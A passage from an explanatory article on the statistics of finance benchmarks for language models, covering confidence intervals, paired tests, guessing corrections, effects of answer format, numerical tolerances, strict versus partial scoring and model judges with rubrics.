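A confidence interval puts a number on this kind of uncertainty. It treats the questions as a sample from a much larger pool of similar ones, and gives the range of true accuracies on the whole pool that are compatible with the observed score. The simplest formula for a 95% interval, with observed accuracy *p* on *n* questions, is

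*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the true accuracy. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.0% on all 540 Level I questions, and the formula gives a margin of 1.4 points either way.

The formula fails when there are few questions and the score is close to 100%. GPT-5 got 11 of the 12 Level II derivatives questions right, or 91.7%, for which the simple formula gives a range from 76% to an impossible 107%. A perfect score is even worse, because the standard error becomes zero, which implies that the result is certain.

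The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It includes each possible true accuracy that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that possible accuracy instead of from the observed score. With *z* = 1.96, its ends are

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For GPT-5's 11 out of 12, this becomes

[ 0.917 + 0.160 ± 1.96 × √(0.00637 + 0.00667) ] / 1.320 = 0.816 ± 0.170

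The interval for GPT-5 runs from about 65% to 99%, so the model might be nearly perfect on derivatives questions of this kind, or it might get a third of them wrong. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.0% on 540 questions, and its Wilson interval is 95.2% to 98.2%, close to the simple formula's result.

The uncertainty about derivatives is probably larger still. Level II questions come four to a case, so the 12 questions cover three cases, and a model that misreads one case may get several questions wrong. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per case and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a case. If *ρ* were 0.2, the 12 questions would carry as much information as 7.5 independent ones.

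Grouping questions by case also weakens evidence that looks consistent across models. Patel and colleagues call ethics a persistent difficulty, and the six leading models they tested got between 17% and 46% of the Level II ethics questions wrong. But all six models answered the same 24 questions, which were based on six cases, so one or two badly worded cases could have lowered every model's score.

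A small category can still reveal a large weakness. At Level III, GPT-5 answered 3 of 12 performance measurement questions correctly (25%), compared with 96 of the other 120 (80%). The Wilson interval for the 25% score runs from 9% to 53%, far below 80%. Here too, the 12 questions come from only three cases, but the gap is wide enough to justify looking at those cases closely.

### Repeated runs measure something else

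Sugiura and colleagues ran every model three times and report how much the overall score varied. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8 ± 0.4. The ± 0.4 measures only how much the model's answers and the marking vary on the same 321 questions, so it isn't a confidence interval. A different set of questions could change the score by much more.

Fable 5 scored 100% in every run of the bank counter exam, so the variation between runs is zero. The Wilson interval for 66 correct answers out of 66 still extends down to 94.5%. For the 24 Nissho questions, where the model also had a perfect score, the interval extends down to 86%.

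The tax exam has 40 questions and awards part marks, so the Wilson formula is only approximate here. It gives a range of 65% to 89% for Fable 5's score of 79.4%. The real range is somewhat narrower because part marks vary less than all-or-nothing ones. Fable 5's lead of 5.7 points over GPT-6 Astra equals a little more than two questions. The exam averages fewer than four questions on each of its 11 subjects, too few to establish how well either model handles a particular tax.

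### Why small groups produce surprising results

Besides grouping tasks by financial domain, Yousefi and colleagues sorted 120 of the RiskReason tasks by the kind of reasoning they require. The largest group has 45 tasks and the smallest, probabilistic reasoning, has 8. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the benchmark overall but scored 75% on the probabilistic tasks, while the next five models each scored 88%.

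Claude passed 6 of the 8 probability tasks, and each of the other five models passed 7. This one-task difference doesn't show that Claude is weak at probability, because the Wilson intervals overlap widely (41% to 93% for Claude and 53% to 98% for the others). Yousefi and colleagues warn readers to treat the small groups as descriptive only. The same caution applies to the 12 derivatives tasks and the 8 enterprise risk tasks.

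The more small categories a benchmark reports, the more likely a model is to score poorly in one of them by chance, and readers may mistake that score for a real weakness. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 90% on every kind of task has about a 19% chance of scoring 75% or less in a category of 8 questions. If the benchmark has ten such categories, there is an 87% chance that the model will score that low in at least one.

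### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more precise than comparing their overall scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both have results for 204 RiskReason tasks. Claude passed 185 of them and Astra 180, which leads to this breakdown:

| | Astra passed | Astra failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude passed** | 175 | 10 |
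| **Claude failed** | 5 | 14 |

On 189 tasks both models had the same result, so these tasks don't help to decide which is better. That leaves the 15 where only one model passed. If the models were equally good, each of the 15 would be like a coin toss, as likely to favour Claude as Astra. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5, in either direction, is

```python
from math import comb
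2 * sum(comb(15, k) for k in range(6)) / 2**15   # 0.30
```

This calculation is an exact McNemar test, which compares paired results, and it produces a p-value. By convention, researchers treat a difference as established when the p-value is below 0.05. Here it is 0.30, so the results don't show that Claude is better than Astra. With 15 such tasks, the split would have to be at least 12 to 3 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Claude's advantage over GPT-6 Sol, 10 tasks to 4, has a p-value of 0.18 and isn't established either.

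A high p-value doesn't show that the models are equal. Claude's lead over Astra is 2.5 points, plus or minus about 3.7, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 1.3 points lower than Astra's to 6.2 points higher. The margin would have been about 6.0 points if each model had been tested on a different set of 204 tasks, because one model might have gotten an easier set.

Equal scores can also hide large differences. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, each passed 92 of the 205 tasks. They had 64 of those tasks in common, and each passed 28 that the other failed. Their results differed on more than a quarter of the benchmark, and together they solved 120 tasks, or 59%. Because each model tried every task only once, some of these differences may be due to luck.

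Yousefi and colleagues cite the long tasks as a sign of a real difference between Phi-4 and DeepSeek. Phi-4 passed 10 of the 30 and DeepSeek passed 5. But even if Phi-4 passed every task that DeepSeek did, the models would differ on only five tasks, all in Phi-4's favor, which gives a p-value of 0.06. Any other overlap gives a higher p-value. The models may well differ on long tasks, but 30 tasks are too few to establish it.

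### How many questions a five-point difference needs

The same reasoning gives a minimum size for a useful category. A split of 5 to 0 falls just short of the usual threshold, while 6 to 0 passes it with a p-value of 0.03. One model must therefore answer at least six more questions correctly than the other for an exact paired test to find a significant difference, and a lead of six is enough only if the other model answers no question correctly that the first one missed. The next table applies this to categories of different sizes and gives the lower end of the Wilson interval for a model that answers every question correctly.

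| Group | Questions | Smallest detectable gap | Lower limit for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskReason, probabilistic | 8 | 75 points | 68% |
| CFA Level II or RiskReason, derivatives | 12 | 50 points | 76% |
| JFinBench, accountancy | 93 | 6.5 points | 96% |
| RiskReason, all tasks | 205 | 2.9 points | 98% |
| CFA Level I, all topics | 540 | 1.1 points | 99% |

These are best cases. To plan a benchmark, researchers usually ask how many questions would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For two models answering the same questions, the approximate number is

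*n* = 7.84 × *d* / *δ*²

where *δ* is the difference in accuracy and *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 0.05 threshold with the 80% chance of detection.

Claude and Astra disagreed on 15 of 204 tasks, so *d* is 0.0735. Detecting a 5-point difference between two such models takes

7.84 × 0.0735 / 0.05² ≈ 230 questions

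Phi-4 and DeepSeek disagreed on 27% of tasks. For models that disagree this often, the number of questions needed to detect a five-point difference in accuracy rises to about 860. If two models with accuracies of 85% and 90% answered separate sets of questions, each set would need about 680 questions to detect that difference.

Making an existing benchmark longer is an inefficient way to reach 230 questions on one subject. Derivatives make up 5.9% of RiskReason, so 230 derivatives questions would require a benchmark of about 3,900 tasks at the same proportions. A mock CFA Level II exam has about six derivatives questions, so reaching 230 would take 39 exams. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, collected 15 official mock exams with 1,560 multiple-choice questions. Only 28 of their Level II questions were on derivatives. All three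 levels together had 118, about half the required number, and these mix short Level I questions with long Level III cases.

Researchers who want to compare models on derivatives would do better to write more derivatives questions, even if the set no longer matches the proportions of the exam. Templates like those in FinChain would make this easy, but the formula assumes that the questions are independent, so they would need to cover many different methods and situations.

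## How the form of the answer changes the score

A model can get credit for a question it can't solve, and how often depends on the form of the answer. On XFinBench, the 2025 set of textbook questions, OpenAI's o1 got 94% of the multiple-choice items right but gave the exact answer to only about 36% of the calculations. The calculations may be harder, but it is also easier to guess a multiple-choice answer than an exact number.

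### True or false

One true-or-false item from Zhang and colleagues describes an investor who expects a big jump in a share's price and holds a strip, which is one call and two puts on that share at the same strike. The statement is that he will profit more from a large rise than from a large fall. If the strike is 100, the call pays 20 when the share rises to 120, but the two puts pay 40 when it falls to 80, so the statement is false.

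Random guessing would get a true/false question about an investor's profit on an options strip right half the time. A model could also earn the mark by answering "false" from the false premise that a strip contains no calls. Because the model only has to judge whether a statement is true, a correct answer doesn't show that it could calculate the profit.

### Multiple choice

Options let a model reach the answer by elimination. Some accountancy questions in JFinBench give four statements, two of them correct, and list the six possible pairs as options. Suppose a model can judge two of the statements and knows nothing about the others. If both are true, it has the answer. If both are false, the answer must be the other pair, which it knows nothing about. If one is true and one false, two options remain and it can guess. The two statements it knows are both true or both false a third of the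 time, so its expected score is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

If the model had to judge each of the four statements separately, without being told that exactly two were correct, it would get them all right only a quarter of the time.

A model can also work backwards from the options. Suppose a project costs 1,000 and pays 600 after one year and 600 after two. The options for its internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the payments are worth what the project costs, are 10%, 13.1% and 20%. The payments are worth 1,041 at 10%, so the rate must be higher, and 917 at 20%, so it must be lower. The model can therefore choose 13.1% without solving for the rate.

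Some prompts encourage models to use the answer options. In a test on CFA Level III questions, *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) told models to evaluate each option and note why it could be right or wrong. This is good advice for an exam candidate, but it is seldom usable in client work because clients' questions rarely come with three possible answers.

Answer options can help even when the question lacks facts the model needs. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects 10,198 practice questions for the CFA and Financial Risk Manager (FRM) qualifications. Of these, 2,573 lack necessary information, such as a table that several questions originally shared. The best of 17 models answered 85.29% of all the questions correctly, or about 8,698. All 17 models missed the same 47 of the 7,625 complete questions, so the best one got at most 7,578 of those right. It must therefore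 have picked the right option on at least 1,120 of the incomplete questions, or 44%. Blind guessing would get about a third of the three-option CFA questions right and a quarter of the four-option FRM questions.

A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly by choosing whichever option looks least wrong, without having ruled out the rest. When *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) turned wrong options into separate true-or-false items, performance fell sharply.

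### Correcting for guesses

There is a standard correction for blind guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses on the rest, and the chance level is *c*. Its score will be *k* + (1 − *k*)*c* on average. Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (score − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

The table applies this to o1's results on XFinBench. It leaves out 146 multiple-choice items with images, which o1 didn't take.

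| Format | Items | Score | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 1,795 | 87.6% | 50% | 75.2% |
| Three options | 615 | 94.0% | 33.3% | 91.0% |
| Calculation, exact answer | 1,679 | 35.8% | about 0% | 35.8% |

The correction lowers the true-or-false score by 12 points but the multiple-choice score by only 3. Scores on calculation questions are still much lower, partly because of rounding. With a tolerance of 0.5%, o1's score on them rises to about 63%.

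The headline score of 67.3% uses the exact answers and depends heavily on the mix of formats:

(1,795 × 87.6 + 615 × 94.0 + 1,679 × 35.8) / 4,089 = 67.3

True-or-false items make up 42% of the full benchmark and 44% of the items in this calculation. Without them, o1 would score 51.4%. If the true-or-false items had been calculations as hard as the existing ones, o1 would have scored about 45%. A program that guessed blindly on every true-or-false and multiple-choice item and skipped the calculations would score 27%.

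The correction works only if models either know the answer or guess blindly. A model that can rule out one of the two wrong options will guess right half the time, and the formula will overestimate how much it knows. If o1 could do this on every multiple-choice item it didn't know, its corrected score would be 88% instead of 91%.

A tempting wrong option lowers scores, because a model that falls for it does worse than a blind guesser. Lin and colleagues found that, on their hardest questions that contained all the necessary information, models chose the same wrong options far more often than random choice would explain. If all 17 models had guessed blindly on the whole set, about 27 questions would have been missed by every model. The actual number was 188, of which 141 lacked necessary information.

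A score can also fall below chance. Mixtral-8x7B got 26.1% on XFinBench's true-or-false items, which the formula turns into −48%. A model that always answered "true" would have done much better, so Mixtral probably gave many answers in a form the marking software couldn't read.

### Numbers, forms and essays

A blind guess at a number is almost never right, so the chance score on calculation questions is close to zero. But a model can misread the question and still get the right number. If it mistakes a table in millions for one in thousands, every ratio it calculates from the table will still be correct, because the error cancels out.

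Numerical items also leave out much of what accountants and analysts do, such as spotting a conflict of interest or explaining a loss clearly to a client. Many existing multiple-choice questions don't make sense without their options, such as those worded "which of the following". In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) removed such questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge set, leaving 7,130 of 12,032.

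An answer form is a series of linked numbers. The longest forms in JFinBench have about 40 blanks, and the score is the share filled in correctly. A model can earn marks by entering the easy figures, including zeros where the answer key has zeros. The number of marks lost to a mistake depends on where it occurs. Suppose a ten-line tax form asks for income, then deductions, taxable income, tax due and so on. A wrong deduction can make every later line wrong, while a similar mistake in the last line loses one mark in ten. The form gives the wrong tax bill in both cases, but a part-mark score doesn't show this.

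Essays come closest to testing whether a model can identify what matters on its own, but they also reward quantity. Sugiura and colleagues score an essay by the share of the answer key's points it covers, and deduct nothing for a false statement unless it contradicts one of those points. A model can therefore raise its score by writing as much as it can about the subject, including things a tax adviser would leave out. Removing the answer options reduces one kind of shortcut, but *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) points out that it shifts the problem to the marking.

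### Experiments that change only the format

To measure the effect of a format, researchers have to ask the same questions in two ways. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with 670 problems in atmospheric science. In one version the model chose from four options, and in the other it had to write a program that computed the answer, without seeing any options. The last column of the table is the corrected multiple-choice score minus the computed score.

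| Model | Four options | After chance correction | Computed, within 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 55.7% | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 29.6% | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 20.8 |

Grading allowed a generous tolerance for computed answers, so near misses don't explain the gap. Defective answer keys explain part of it. Without the questions whose keys looked wrong, the gap was 12 to 27 points. Ran and colleagues put it at 12 to 39 points across models, with and without those questions.

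The models' responses show how they gained these points. When a model's answer was far off without options, it often calculated the same wrong value in the multiple-choice version and then picked the nearest option. Some responses included a statement that the calculated value was not among the options.

Having to write a program could also have lowered the computed scores. But on a separate set of problems, writing programs instead of working in words changed the score of each model that could code well by no more than about 3 points. For the weakest models in the table, the gap may overstate the effect of the options.

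Raman and colleagues compared formats for 27 models on 15 benchmarks, and they define exploitation as the part of a multiple-choice score that neither solving nor blind guessing explains. If a model scores *A*ₙ with no options and *A*ₒ with *k* options, exploitation is

*E* = *A*ₒ − [*A*ₙ + (1 − *A*ₙ)/*k*]

The part in square brackets is the score of a model that solves the same questions as before and guesses on the rest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in the table above, this comes to 61.9 + 38.1/4 = 71.4%. Its actual score was 94.5%, so exploitation was 23 points. (The table's gap of 30.8 is larger because the chance correction stretches the scale.)

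When a test removes its answer options, scores fall partly because models can no longer guess from a short list. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) removed the four options from 79 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark and used a panel of five models to mark the free answers. Mean accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. A model that solves 51% of the questions and guesses on the rest would score 63% with options, so guessing accounts for about 12 of the 15 points lost. The best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%, and guessing explains only about 6 of those 14 points. The options helped that model in other ways for the remaining 8.

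This fits the broader pattern in Raman and colleagues' results, where large models that could see the options while reasoning gained the most. When models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how they did without options. Delaying the options works poorly for models trained to reason at length, because they can start reasoning again once the options appear.

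Another remedy is to replace the right answer with "none of the above" in some questions, so that a model that picks the nearest option gets them wrong. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy fell by 66.3% in business ethics but by only 18% in college mathematics, probably because a model can calculate a mathematical answer without using the options but has to compare ethical judgements with one another. Finance exams include both kinds of question, so this change could lower a model's ethics score far more than its derivatives score.

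Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this on finance questions. The closest is on STEER-ME, an economics benchmark with numbers or formulas as answers, which is one of the 15 that Raman and colleagues used. A finance version wouldn't be hard to run, because *DianJin-R1* (2025) includes a prompt for rewriting multiple-choice questions from Chinese finance exams as open questions with a single standard answer, and scores on the two versions could then be compared. I expect a clear gap on derivatives calculations, which, like the atmospheric ones, depend on formulas and take several steps.

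### When written answers score higher

Models don't always do worse without answer options. Patel and colleagues separately scored the multiple-choice and constructed-response halves of their mock CFA Level III exams. Candidates answer constructed-response questions in their own words or figures. These are the results when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Multiple choice | Constructed response |
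|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 80.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| Grok 4 | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.2% | 79.0% |

Three models scored higher on the written questions than on the multiple-choice ones, and three scored lower. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored higher on the written questions with or without the step-by-step instruction. Without it, the model scored 86.6% on the written questions and 81.8% on the multiple-choice ones. Correcting for guessing would widen that gap by lowering the multiple-choice score, since a random guess among three options is right a third of the time.

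This is evidence that options don't always raise scores, but it doesn't measure the effect of the format, because the two halves of the exam contain different questions. They also award marks differently, since only the written half gives credit for partly correct answers. If a written question has three points and a model has an 80% chance of earning each one independently, it will average 80% with part marks but earn all three points only 51% of the time.

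Length may also have raised the written scores. The model o4-mini marked the written answers, and Patel and colleagues warn that model markers can give longer answers higher marks. Asking Gemini 3.0 Pro to explain its reasoning raised its written score by 5.4 points and lowered its multiple-choice score by 1.5.

### When the subject changes with the format

A low score in one category may come from the subject or from the format of the answers. If the two always change together, you can't tell from the score which one lowered it, a problem known as confounding. Every model scores lowest on the tax exam in JFinBench, which is also the only exam with essays and has 17 of the benchmark's 18 answer forms. Claude Fable 5's 79.4% on that exam could therefore reflect weakness in tax, in essays and answer forms, or in both.

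Fable 5 scored 100% on the financial planning exam, which covers tax planning and inheritance through multiple-choice and short-answer questions, including some on how much inheritance tax a household owes. So the model can handle at least some tax questions when the answers are short. However, the tax accountant exam probably has harder questions, which would lower the score in any format.

The errors that Sugiura and colleagues describe also involve both missing knowledge and the answer format. Models often stated the purpose of a law correctly but couldn't reproduce its list of requirements. This counts as missing knowledge, but the same model might spot the wrong requirement if a multiple-choice question listed them. Asking the same tax questions in both formats would show how much of the weakness is due to the essays and forms.

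### Why researchers keep multiple choice

*FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for and against multiple-choice questions, which make up 2,712 of the 3,993 questions in its eight datasets. Developers can run such questions quickly and often during training, and use them to compare successive versions of a model consistently. They can also read the probability that the model assigns to each option, without interpreting a written answer.

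The researchers accept that elimination and patterns in the options can make multiple-choice questions easier, and that a multiple-choice score doesn't guarantee equal ability in professional work. As a compromise, they include three datasets with numerical and short answers. This makes the benchmark more varied, but it brings back the confounding of format with content, because each dataset uses one kind of format. The CFA-style questions are all multiple choice, and the questions on derivatives trading all require a number or a short answer.

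Fino1-8B, a small model specialised in finance, scored 52.3% on the CFA-style Level 1 questions and 18.2% on derivatives trading. If the Level 1 questions have three options, as real CFA questions do, correcting for guessing lowers the Level 1 score to 28.4%. The gap then shrinks from 34 points to 10, which removes most of the model's apparent weakness in derivatives.

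## How answers are marked

Benchmarks usually mark a numerical answer right if its relative error, the difference from the answer key as a percentage of the key, is within a set tolerance. FinanceReasoning's tolerance is 0.2%. Tang and colleagues report that BizBench, a 2024 collection of business and finance questions, allows 1%, and that FinanceMath ignores units and signs.

### What a tolerance forgives

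A small rounding error can become a much larger percentage error when the solution subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In one FinanceReasoning question, a man borrows $250,000 for 30 years at 3.75%, and the model must work out how much of the loan he pays off in the first 12 months. DeepSeek-R1 calculated that he would still owe $245,366.50, which is about $37, or 0.015%, below the correct balance of $245,403.05. Subtracting its balance from the loan gave $4,634 paid off instead of $4,597, where the same $37 is an error of 0.8%.

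The table shows how four of R1's wrong answers would fare under different tolerances.

| Question | Key | R1's answer | Cause | Relative error | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repaid in a year | 4,597 | 4,634 | Inexact arithmetic | 0.80% | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Value of a put option | 5.46 | 5.44 | Rounding | 0.37% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Value of a two-year bond | 854.466 | 851.299 | Wrong interest rate | 0.37% | Wrong | Right | Right |
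| Return on soybean futures | 0.853 | 1.537 | Omitted a loss | 80% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The put and the bond have the same relative error for different reasons. On the put, R1 used the right formula but rounded too early. On the bond, it added a risk premium of 0.4 percentage points to the interest rate in both years, but the premium should have applied only in the second. This is a mistake in method, though it barely changes the price. Any relative tolerance that passes the put also passes the bond, so a marker has to read the working to tell the rounding error from the mistake in method.

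A tight tolerance can also punish correct rounding. Rounding to two decimal places changes a number by up to 0.005, which can exceed 0.2% of any answer smaller than 2.5. One FinanceMath question asks for the total return of a fund that gained 14%, lost 10% and then lost 2%:

1.14 × 0.90 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.00548, or 0.548%

A model that answers 0.55% is off by 0.36% and would fail. Tang and colleagues solved this problem by instructing models to give three decimal places.

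### When a profit counts as a loss

A marking rule that ignores signs treats a profit of $3 million and a loss of $3 million as the same answer. A short program shows the difference:

```python
def is_correct(answer, key, tolerance, ignore_sign=False):
    if ignore_sign:
        answer, key = abs(answer), abs(key)
    return abs(answer - key) <= tolerance * abs(key)

is_correct(-3, 3, 0.01)                    # False
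is_correct(-3, 3, 0.01, ignore_sign=True)  # True
```

In the earlier consolidation question from FinanceMath, Company A's liabilities rose by 25. An answer of −25 would mean they fell, but it would still be marked correct. The marking also ignores units, so 25 thousand and 25 million count as the same answer.

The marking is lenient because many questions don't specify the answer's format. Asked for "the loss", one model may write 3 and another −3. One question in an older set asked for the change in a company's cost of revenue, which fell from 51,896 to 48,881. The answer could be −3,015, −5.81% or −0.0581. Tang and colleagues reworded it to ask for the percentage change, as a percentage with two decimal places, which is specific enough for a strict rule to be fair.

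Clear instructions can raise scores even when the marking gets stricter. On 795 questions adapted from FinQA, DeepSeek-V3 scored 61.8% under the old rules and 85.4% after a revision in which Tang and colleagues also corrected or reworded 14.2% of the questions. Even if V3 had answered all of those wrong before and right afterwards, they would explain only 14 of the 24 points gained. Much of the rest probably comes from the instructions on format, which would mean that the old score partly measured how often the model's answers happened to match the expected format.

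### A half-percent margin on XFinBench

Zhang and colleagues marked the calculations in XFinBench twice. Exact matching requires the same number as the answer key, while a more lenient rule accepts any answer "within a 0.5% error margin of the correct answer".

One of their questions concerns a share that will pay $1.50 in one year and $45 in two, when investors require a return of 15%. What equal payment in each year would be worth the same today? The two payments are worth

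1.50 / 1.15 + 45 / 1.15² = 35.33

and $1 in each year is worth 1 / 1.15 + 1 / 1.15² = 1.6257. The answer is therefore 35.33 / 1.6257 = 21.73. A model that rounds 1.6257 to 1.63 gets 21.67, which is about 0.3% too low. Exact matching fails this answer and the half-percent margin passes it.

The choice of marking rule greatly affects the scores. These results are for calculation questions without tables, with the models working in words.

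| | Exact match | Within 0.5% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.2% | 62.0% | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | 30.1% | 47.0% | 16.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.8% | 46.9% | 17.1 |
| Human experts | 63.8% | 77.6% | 13.8 |

o1 leads GPT-4o by only 4 points under exact matching, but by 15 points when answers within the margin are accepted. The human experts, who had ordinary calculators, gained the least from the margin.

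o1's headline score of 67.3% uses exact matching, although a footnote says that calculation results include the margin unless stated otherwise. With the margin, o1 gets 62.9% of all calculations right, including those with tables, and its headline score becomes

(1,795 × 87.6 + 615 × 94.0 + 1,679 × 62.9) / 4,089 = 78.4

Under the same weights, the human experts score about 86%. The gap between them and o1 would then be about 8 points, not the 12.5 that Zhang and colleagues report, so the marking rule accounts for more than a third of the published gap.

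The more lenient score is probably the better guide to whether o1 could solve the problems. Annotators read 400 of its answers and found that 55.2% followed a correct method, with no intermediate rounding errors or misused formulas, but only about 36% of its answers matched the key exactly. So roughly a fifth of its answers didn't match the key even though the annotators recorded no fault in them, perhaps because the solution manual had rounded its own intermediate figures.

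Some answers reached by a sound method still fall outside the margin. GPT-4o used a correct formula to value a one-month call option and got 1.706, while the answer key has 1.69. The error is 0.9%, which would be within BizBench's 1% tolerance.

### All or nothing

Many risk questions ask for several results at once, such as a loss, a margin call and a new leverage ratio. Under strict scoring, the model gets the mark only if every one is right. This makes long answers hard to pass even for an accurate model. If each field is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, an answer with *n* fields is fully right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% accuracy per field, this gives:

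| Fields | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 25 | 60% |

To get 25 fields right nine times out of ten, a model would need 99.6% accuracy on each.

In practice errors aren't independent, because one wrong balance early in a chain can make every figure that depends on it wrong. Mistakes are then concentrated in fewer answers, so more answers are fully correct than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where one error always makes every field wrong, 98% accuracy per field would mean that 98% of answers are fully correct, however many fields each answer has.

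Yousefi and colleagues use strict scoring in RiskReason. For each task they drew a diagram of the calculation whose output nodes are the final results. The next table pools the answers of all eleven models on the 175 standard tasks.

| Output nodes | Answers | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 957 | 621 | 64.9% |
| 4 to 9 | 724 | 412 | 56.9% |
| 10 or more | 242 | 114 | 47.1% |

In a regression that allows for differences between models and between sources of tasks, each doubling of one plus the number of output nodes multiplies the odds of passing by about 0.48 (the odds ratio). The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. For example, if a model passes 80% of tasks with three output nodes, its odds are 4. Going to seven nodes doubles one plus the number of nodes from 4 to 8, so the odds fall to 4 × 0.48 = 1.92, a pass rate of 66%. At 15 nodes, the pass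 rate is 48%.

Strict scoring alone could produce this pattern, even if tasks with many outputs don't need harder reasoning. If the model passes 80% of three-field tasks and its errors are independent, its accuracy per field is about 93%. At the same accuracy per field, it would pass 59% of seven-field tasks and 33% of 15-field tasks, which is a steeper fall than the one in the regression.

The data have other limits. The diagrams include some output nodes that the grader never checks, and the bottom row of the table is based on only 22 tasks. Yousefi and colleagues describe the result as an association, not an effect of complexity. They found no equally clear link between the pass rate and the longest chain of dependent steps, which is a more direct measure of how much reasoning a task needs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 93% of the long tasks, slightly more than its 90% on the standard ones.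 A better test would give models the same scenario twice, asking once for every figure and once for only the last.

### What partial credit hides

An alternative is to give partial credit for each correct field. On one of the long RiskReason tasks, DianJin-R1-7B, a small Chinese model specialised in finance, got 24 of 25 fields right, which would earn it 96%. Its one error was the permitted distribution, the amount available to pay out. The model gave $2.4 million instead of $0.4 million, so anyone who acted on the answer would pay out $2 million too much.

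Strict scoring correctly fails this answer, but it also fails answers with no financial mistake. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed two of the 30 long tasks. In one, it got the main borrowing and cash figures right, but some descriptions of events were missing or differed from the answer key. In the other, it got the cash flows and their effect on capital right, but wrote some signs and percentages in a different form from the key.

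An answer with a $2 million mistake gets about the same mark as one with a mislabelled field, which is zero under strict scoring and nearly full marks under partial credit. One solution is to decide in advance which fields the user would act on, require those to be right, and give partial credit for the rest. Yousefi and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the accuracy of the numbers, the validity of the decision and the completeness of the answer separately.

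A benchmark can also combine partial credit with all-or-nothing marking. In JFinBench, Sugiura and colleagues give part marks for answer forms but no credit for a short answer unless every blank is right. A model that gets two out of three blanks right would earn two-thirds of the mark on a form but nothing on a short answer.

### Model judges and rubrics

Explanations and recommendations need a different method because software can't compare them numerically with an answer key. Researchers usually write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain, and have a language model mark the answer against it.

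Suppose a question asks how to protect a $12 million share portfolio against a fall in the market, using futures contracts that each cover $150,000 of shares. The portfolio moves by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%, so the investor should sell

12,000,000 × 1.2 / 150,000 = 96 contracts

A rubric might give one point for selling futures, one for the number of contracts, 96, and one for explaining that gains on the futures offset losses on the shares. An answer that explains the principle but recommends buying 96 contracts could earn two points out of three, even though following it would double the investor's exposure to the market.

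A judge can also give points that the rubric doesn't justify. In the CFA study by Patel and colleagues, the judge (o4-mini) received the case, the question, a reference answer, the rubric and the response, and returned a whole number of points. Its instructions were to follow the rubric exactly, but also to consider "reasoning quality" and "communication clarity", so a fluent answer could earn points for style.

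Patel and colleagues warn that judges, besides favouring long answers, may miss small gaps in logic that an expert would penalise. The study offers an indirect check on the preference for length, because each model answered once when told to be direct and once when told to show its thinking. The table shows how many points the second instruction added at Level III.

| Model | Written answers | Multiple choice |
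|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +9.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +5.6 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.6 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| **Average** | **+4.3** | **+0.4** |

Showing the reasoning raised scores on written answers much more than on multiple-choice ones, which need no judge. A judge biased toward longer answers would produce this gap, but a fair judge could also produce it, since a model that shows its working can earn points for correct steps, while a bare wrong answer earns none. Adding empty sentences to the same answers and marking them again would help separate the two explanations. Patel and colleagues call for CFA charterholders to check the marking, and until someone does, they treat the written scores as approximate.

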